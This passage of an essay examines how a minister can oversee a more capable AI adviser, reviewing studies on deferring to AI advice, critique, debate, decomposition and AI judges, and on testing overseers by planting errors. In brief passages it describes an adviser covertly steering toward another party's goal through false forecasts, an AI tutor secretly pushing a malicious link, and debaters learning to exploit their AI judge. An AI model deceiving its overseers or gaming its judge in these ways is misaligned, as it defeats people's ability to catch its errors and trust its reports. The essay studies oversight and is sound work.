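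### Is deferring to a better adviser good judgment?

The blogger in effect advises the chess player to defer at the critical moment, and there is a strong case that this is good judgment. A minister who signs after studying her adviser's record and comparing it with her own is judging the adviser instead of the draft. People do the same when they choose a surgeon and don't supervise the operation. In one of the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, while people working alone managed 51%, barely better than chance. People who insisted on their own opinions in that task would have done better by taking more of the AI's advice.

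The case against is that a record is an average, so it can conceal frequent errors on one kind of draft. Suppose the adviser is right on 99% of 1,000 drafts, but six of its ten errors are among the 20 emergency orders. It is then right on only 70% of those orders, and the minister needs a ratio of just 2.3 for her overrides to do more good than harm. Since her ratio is 12, she should read every emergency order herself rather than sign it on the strength of the overall record.

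An adviser's track record can also go out of date, because the supplier replaces the model or the world changes in a way that its training didn't cover. Bainbridge's point about skills suggests that a minister who defers to the adviser for five years may lose the ability to notice when it no longer deserves her trust. The public also gave the decision to her, and an adviser's accuracy doesn't entitle it to govern. This objection has more force when the question is what a hospital is for than when it is how many patients the hospital treats.

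Both sides can be right about different ministers. A minister who signs everything her adviser recommends is showing good judgment only if she would stop when the evidence changed. Otherwise she is acting out of habit. The catch rate can't distinguish the two cases because it is zero in both.

A tester can separate them by changing the evidence about the adviser. For example, the tester could install a weaker model for building permits and truthfully tell the minister that its accuracy on permits has fallen to 80%. At 80%, she needs a ratio of only 4, so she should start reading permits and rejecting the ones she thinks are wrong. If she keeps signing them unread, the adviser's record was never her reason for signing. This test works even if she couldn't have found any errors in the stronger model's drafts. But it requires somebody other than the adviser to keep an honest record, and for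 the hardest decisions such a record may not exist.

### Deciding separately

A government can also avoid asking anyone to recognize bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* tested a procedure in which a person and an AI decide each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. Across ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

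Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who received the advice directly gave up their own wrong answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than giving the advice directly. It still did better overall because the AI was right much more often than wrong.

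Whether it also beats the AI alone depends on how good the people are. If each person is right on a share *p* of cases, the AI on a share *a*, and all their mistakes are independent, the procedure is right on a share

*p*² + 2*a* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

because either both people are right, or exactly one is and the AI sides with that person. This exceeds *a* only when

[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]² > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

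To improve on an AI that is right 77% of the time, two people each have to be right about 65% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, each has to be right about 91% of the time. Two people can therefore improve on an adviser that is much better than either of them, which a single person with a ratio of 12 can't do by overriding it.

The real bar is higher, because people and AIs often go wrong on the same cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The procedure also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to decide every case without help, and the ten datasets needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In return, the people stay in practice, and the government gets a continuous record of how well they judge by themselves.

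### Where people can still find mistakes

An adviser doesn't become better than its principal at everything at once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on all four tries.

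The people who tried the original version of each question answered about 91% correctly, which is below the best models' score on a single try. But the minister benefits because people and models make mistakes on different kinds of questions. Models did worst on pictures, which people found easiest, and best on mathematical and rule-following tasks, where people made the most mistakes. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, though people and models answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is meaningful. A person who is less accurate overall can therefore still catch a model's error in reading a photograph or a scanned table, often in about a minute.

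Some of the models' mistakes have counterparts in government. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that made the question different. An adviser might likewise apply the usual argument for closing a small hospital to the one valley where it doesn't hold.

Knowing when to look is harder. Among the 12 best models, most question groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants. An adviser that has counted the beds correctly on nine floor plans may still miscount them on the tenth, so the minister can't rely on a few successful checks. How often this would happen in her work is unknown, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. The results are still useful to testers, because a miscounted floor plan is an error that people can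 see, testers can plant and good models make.

Experts can also find fault with work without having to check its details. In 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five outside experts an AI-written proof to check. The proof was meant to show that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the forces inside atomic nuclei, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for the committee was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced."

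The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier work on which it rests. A computer that checks whether every step follows can't detect either problem. To catch them, the committee members had to know what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory and who had worked on it before, but they didn't have to be better than the AI at proving theorems.

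### Errors of aim

The main error the committee caught resembles an error of aim, in which sound work serves the wrong goal. The limit may seem not to apply to such errors. The adviser may know more than the minister about hospitals, roads and budgets, but her goal determines which plan is right. If she wants every village within 30 minutes of an emergency ward, and the draft minimizes the cost per patient, she can reject the draft without knowing more than the adviser about anything. The share of these errors she catches needn't fall as the adviser improves. Testers can also keep planting such errors, as long as they have a record of what she wants.

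But this works only while she can see how the plan bears on the goal. All 17 players in the chess world final had the same simple goal, to win. They still had to trust their engines on whether a particular rook move would help, because the consequences were too complex to follow.

Governments face the same difficulty. Suppose the adviser proposes a new formula for paying ambulance companies. Whether the villages stay within 30 minutes of a ward depends on which companies merge, where they put their stations and how many paramedics leave over the next six years. The minister knows exactly what she wants, but only the adviser can predict whether the formula will deliver it. If somebody has configured the adviser to save the finance ministry money, it can falsely predict short journeys, and the draft will seem to serve her goal. The adviser's wrong aim is then hidden in a wrong forecast, which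 she can't detect.

She can recover some control by asking for predictions that she can understand and someone else can check. The adviser might have to state how long the journey from each village will take next June. If the journeys turn out longer, she can object without understanding the formula. Such predictions won't expose a plan that goes well in its first year and fails in its sixth, and their results come too late if the first step is to demolish a hospital. She could ask other AIs to criticize the forecast or debate it in front of her, but then she would have to decide which of several superior advisers to believe.

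## Catching errors with another AI's help

A minister who can't find the flaw in a more capable AI adviser's draft may still recognize it when somebody points it out. Suppose a second AI tells her that the draft compares death rates among old rural patients with those among young city patients. She can then check the patients' ages instead of searching 40 pages for a weakness.

Researchers call the general aim scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. One method is critique, in which one AI lists the problems in another's answer. Another is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Both depend on it being easier to confirm a named error than to find one. A third method is decomposition, in which an AI splits a hard question into parts, in the hope that a person who can't judge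 the whole can judge the parts.

### When a named error is easy to confirm

The premise that an error is easier to confirm than to find clearly holds for an invented court case. Without help, a reader would have to look up every citation in the brief to find it, but confirming it takes a single search. The premise also holds for the biology video in which 12 experts accepted a false account of meiosis, since any of them could have confirmed the AI's objection in a textbook.

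Help from a second AI fails when its objection is as hard to assess as the draft. If the critic says that closing the hospital will overwhelm the ambulance service within six years, checking that claim requires the same sort of forecast that the minister couldn't check before. It also fails when a mistake has no single location, such as when a plan makes slightly optimistic assumptions in 30 places and each is defensible alone. And if the critic finds nothing, she has no specific error to check and must still judge the whole draft herself.

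Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a version of the premise on 32 graduates. Some answered exam questions alone. Others saw two of those answers, with the reasoning, and then gave their own. In a third round, participants also saw two of the second round's assessments. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then 91%. Some gain was likely anyway, because later rounds had more of other people's work to draw on, so the researchers also let several people from an earlier round vote, to equalize the total effort. On that comparison, assessing answers beat answering by about five points on three of the five exams and made little difference on the other two. Assessing the assessments added between zero and four points, on exams of 64 questions each. These results give the premise some support when people assess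 answers, but not much when they assess other people's assessments.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. It caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who took about 50 minutes per program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also objected to some answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", and a reviewer who saw the objection found a serious problem in 24% of these answers. Second reviewers without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers, but CriticGPT had an advantage in this comparison because it had chosen which answers to object to. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. The inserted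 bugs were harder to spot than natural ones, and the study didn't cover bugs spread across many lines. Researchers have since used debate to train models as well as to inform people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes one such effort that improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit their AI judge's weaknesses, and another that made models less likely to cheat their training signal.

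### Debates in front of people

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether a factual claim about the disease was true, questioned OpenAI's GPT-4o over three rounds, and judged the claim again. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In another 448, a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time.

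Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, either read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and then chose again.

| Study | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
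| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Chance may explain part of the seemingly larger 2026 gain. It started from an unusually low 41.3%, and people who guessed both times would be right half the time on the second attempt. Another group in the same study, which read a debate before discussing it, rose from 52% to 63%, though that gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

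Debate seems to help mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. Among participants with mainstream views in Rahman and colleagues' study, those who started with a wrong answer corrected it about equally often after a debate (43%) and after hearing one adviser (42%). Those who started with a right answer abandoned it 13% of the time after a debate and 36% after hearing one adviser. Skeptical participants gained less from having a debate instead of a single adviser, and chance could explain the difference.

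In both experiments, exactly one debater was right, and each side was equally likely to be right. But if a minister's adviser is right 98% of the time, an AI that always argues against the adviser's draft will be attacking a good one 98% of the time. Suppose she sides with the truth in 70% of debates, whichever side it is on. Over 1,000 drafts, she would stop 14 of the 20 bad ones and reject 294 of the 980 good ones. Her catch rate would be 2.3 times her false-alarm rate. If rejecting a good draft does as much harm as stopping a bad one does good, that ratio must be above 49 for her rejections to do more good than harm. She could do better by remembering that the draft is usually right, or by using a critic that is free to agree with it. Neither experiment tested people under those conditions.

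### Splitting the question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions about which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the model split each question into subtasks and answered them, and participants helped with those where its confidence was low. The model then combined the results into a final answer.

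| Help | Correct when the AI alone was right (46 questions) | Correct when the AI alone was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The AI's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the candidate answers produced a gain of 17.4 points on questions the AI got right by itself and 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. Only the first gain was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, and participants did adopt a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. But the 12.1-point difference between the gains is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so it is likely, but not established, that the answers helped more when the AI was right.

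The subtasks didn't produce this asymmetry, but they also didn't significantly help in either column. Xu and colleagues suggest that participants avoided overreliance because they didn't see the model's answers, though the paper describes a screen that shows a proposed answer beside each subtask.

Results varied widely between tasks, though each task had few questions. Splitting helped on questions that required a chain of facts people could look up one at a time, raising the number of correct majority answers from 9 to 11 out of 20. On 17 questions about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, people alone got 9 right and the split version got none. In one transcript, a tutor was secretly trying to make a user click a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, the tutor's supposed subject, and none of them covered the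 tutor's behavior.

The same thing could happen with a hospital plan. An AI might split it into patient numbers, driving times and staff costs, and the minister might check all three without anybody asking the most important question, which is whose goal the plan serves. Decomposition is therefore a poor way to look for mistakes in a plan's aim, unless somebody makes the aim one of the parts.

### AI judges

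Other experiments use an AI as the judge. They test the premise more directly, but their results shouldn't be substituted for results with people. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked the same model to assess whole mathematical solutions and single alleged errors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on alleged errors. The second task leaves out errors that nobody alleges, so a separate part of their system searches for those. The system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers gave it.

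Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree or disagree with an answer. On code and logic puzzles, this improved the judge's score in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge verified less when the critic was involved. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable improvement.

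Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge their debates. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o with a human persona scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for people. A government might use such a judge to screen drafts, but this would not test the minister's own judgment.

### Whose catch is it?

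Suppose a critic tells two ministers that the draft's comparison of death rates ignores the patients' ages. One opens the hospital's records, sees that the rural patients are 15 years older on average, and realizes that the comparison proves nothing. The other just finds the critic's objection more convincing than the adviser's reply. Both send the draft back, so a tester who counts rejections gives them equal credit.

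The first minister needed help to find the flaw, but she judged it herself. People often need somebody else to point out a problem, and a judge who accepts a barrister's point is still judging. The second minister has left both the search and the judgment to machines. She resembles Polyanna, who believes whatever anyone says, except that she believes whoever is most persuasive. She would have sent back a sound draft just as readily if the note had been nonsense.

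A minister might side with the critic because nine in ten of its past objections were right. This is an intermediate case. She is judging a track record, as is a minister who defers to a proven adviser.

Asking the two ministers for reasons distinguishes them less well when there is a critic, because either can repeat the reasons in the critic's note. Asking what would make the objection fail reveals more. The first minister can answer that it would fail if the two groups of patients were the same age. A tester can also check whether she notices the same flaw, without help, in a later draft that compares exam results at a selective school and an ordinary one.

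Carro and colleagues tried a mild version of this second check. After a debate about one statement, some participants answered a question about a related one, and 58% were right. The margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have learned something that carried over or may have been guessing.

If the government only wants fewer bad orders, it can score the minister and her AI critic as one system. But if the tester wants to know whether the minister is still using her own judgment, it matters who caught the errors. A minister who forwards everything a good critic finds has only reached the AI floor, the score anyone could get by using that critic.

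### Planting errors in the critic

A tester can tell the two ministers apart by having the critic make mistakes too. The critic should sometimes raise a false objection to a sound draft and sometimes miss a real flaw.

| Draft | Critic | Minister who checks objections | Minister who follows the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Names the real flaw | Rejects | Rejects |
| Bad | Names a false flaw | Dismisses the objection, and may find the real flaw | Rejects, for the wrong reason |
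| Bad | Finds nothing | Rejects only if she finds the flaw herself | Signs |
| Sound | Names a false flaw | Signs | Rejects |
| Sound | Finds nothing | Signs | Signs |

A good critic nearly always produces the outcomes in the first and last rows, which don't reveal any difference between the ministers. False objections to sound drafts are the most informative, such as a claim that the draft counts each patient twice when the records show that it doesn't. Missed flaws test whether a minister still reads drafts that the critic has passed. A minister who follows a false objection makes a commission error, and one who relaxes because the critic is silent makes an omission error. Both errors show automation bias toward the critic rather than the adviser.

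The tester can score responses to objections the same way as responses to advice in the earlier tests. Suppose each minister receives 20 real objections and 20 planted false ones, and each accepts 18 of the real ones. If the first also accepts three of the false ones, her d′ for telling real objections from false ones is 2.3. If the second accepts 17 of the false ones, her d′ is 0.2, even though she accepted just as many real objections as the first.

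The closest existing evidence comes from cases where Rahman and colleagues' single adviser argued against a participant's first answer, in effect acting as a critic. Participants gave way to 75% of its right objections and 51% of its wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.6, so they could tell the two apart, but not well. The results were more hopeful for the contractors who worked with CriticGPT. They commonly deleted some of its comments, and their edited critiques contained fewer false reports than CriticGPT's own while catching similar numbers of bugs. They seldom added a problem that it had missed.

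Planting errors in the critic carries much the same risks as planting them in drafts, except that a false objection can block a good order instead of letting a bad one through. Real critics already raise false objections, so a tester may be able to use those instead, once someone has identified them.

### Where the checking can stop

A minister who suspects the critic can ask a third AI whether its objection is sound. Her score on false objections then measures the third AI's judgment. The tester can plant errors in that AI too, and she can consult a fourth, but however many she consults, it remains unclear whether she understood the last reply or merely believed it. The tester has a similar problem, because planting a false objection requires knowing that it is false, and that is impossible for errors nobody can see.

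More levels of AI critique don't seem to help people for long. Wen and colleagues gave people mathematics questions that were too hard for most of them. The participants got 44% right on their own, 69% after seeing two answers from an AI model, 70% after also seeing its critiques of those answers, and 66% after seeing critiques of the critiques as well. The final drop was three questions out of 64, so it may be chance, but the improvement had stopped. The last level of critiques was right 64% of the time by itself, so the participants added very little.

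The regress ends when the minister reaches something she can check without trusting another adviser. The accounts of a bankrupt firm will do, if she can read them, and so will a formal proof that a computer has checked. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, set out the general condition. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the adviser says in its defense. If that chance is at least *q* for each of *k* independent checks, a false claim survives all of them with a probability of at most

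(1 − *q*)^*k*

The number of checks needed depends on *q*. Suppose the adviser says that its roster covers all 200 ambulance shifts, but one is uncovered. A minister who looks at different shifts at random must check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the gap. Some calculations need far fewer checks. To test whether the adviser has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, an official can multiply the factors and the supposed answer by the same random column of zeros and ones, and see whether the results match. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time, so it passes ten tests, with a new random column each time, less than once in 1,000.

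People also make mistakes while checking, and more checks mean more chances to reject a true claim. If the minister wrongly fails a true claim on 2% of checks, and one failure is enough for rejection, then with 20 checks she will reject a true claim about a third of the time. It makes sense to let a computer do these checks wherever it can.

| Kind of advice | What can end the regress | What she still has to judge |
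|---|---|---|
| A theorem, or a guarantee about software | A proof that a computer checks | Whether the formal statement says what she wanted |
| A roster or a budget | A program that tests every requirement against the records | Whether the requirements are complete and the records true |
| A claim about a document | The document | Whether the document is reliable |
| A forecast | The outcome, when it arrives | Whether to act before then |

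The first row is less secure than it looks. A computer had already confirmed that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof was valid, but the experts who examined it still found that the theorem was too weak. The last row covers much of what ministers decide, such as whether closing a hospital will save lives, which no program can prove.

A critic can still help with such a plan by pointing to the parts she can check. If the critic says three villages will be 50 minutes from the nearest ward, she can have somebody drive the route. She wanted every village within 30 minutes, so if the drive takes 50, she can reject the plan without asking another AI whether the critic was right.
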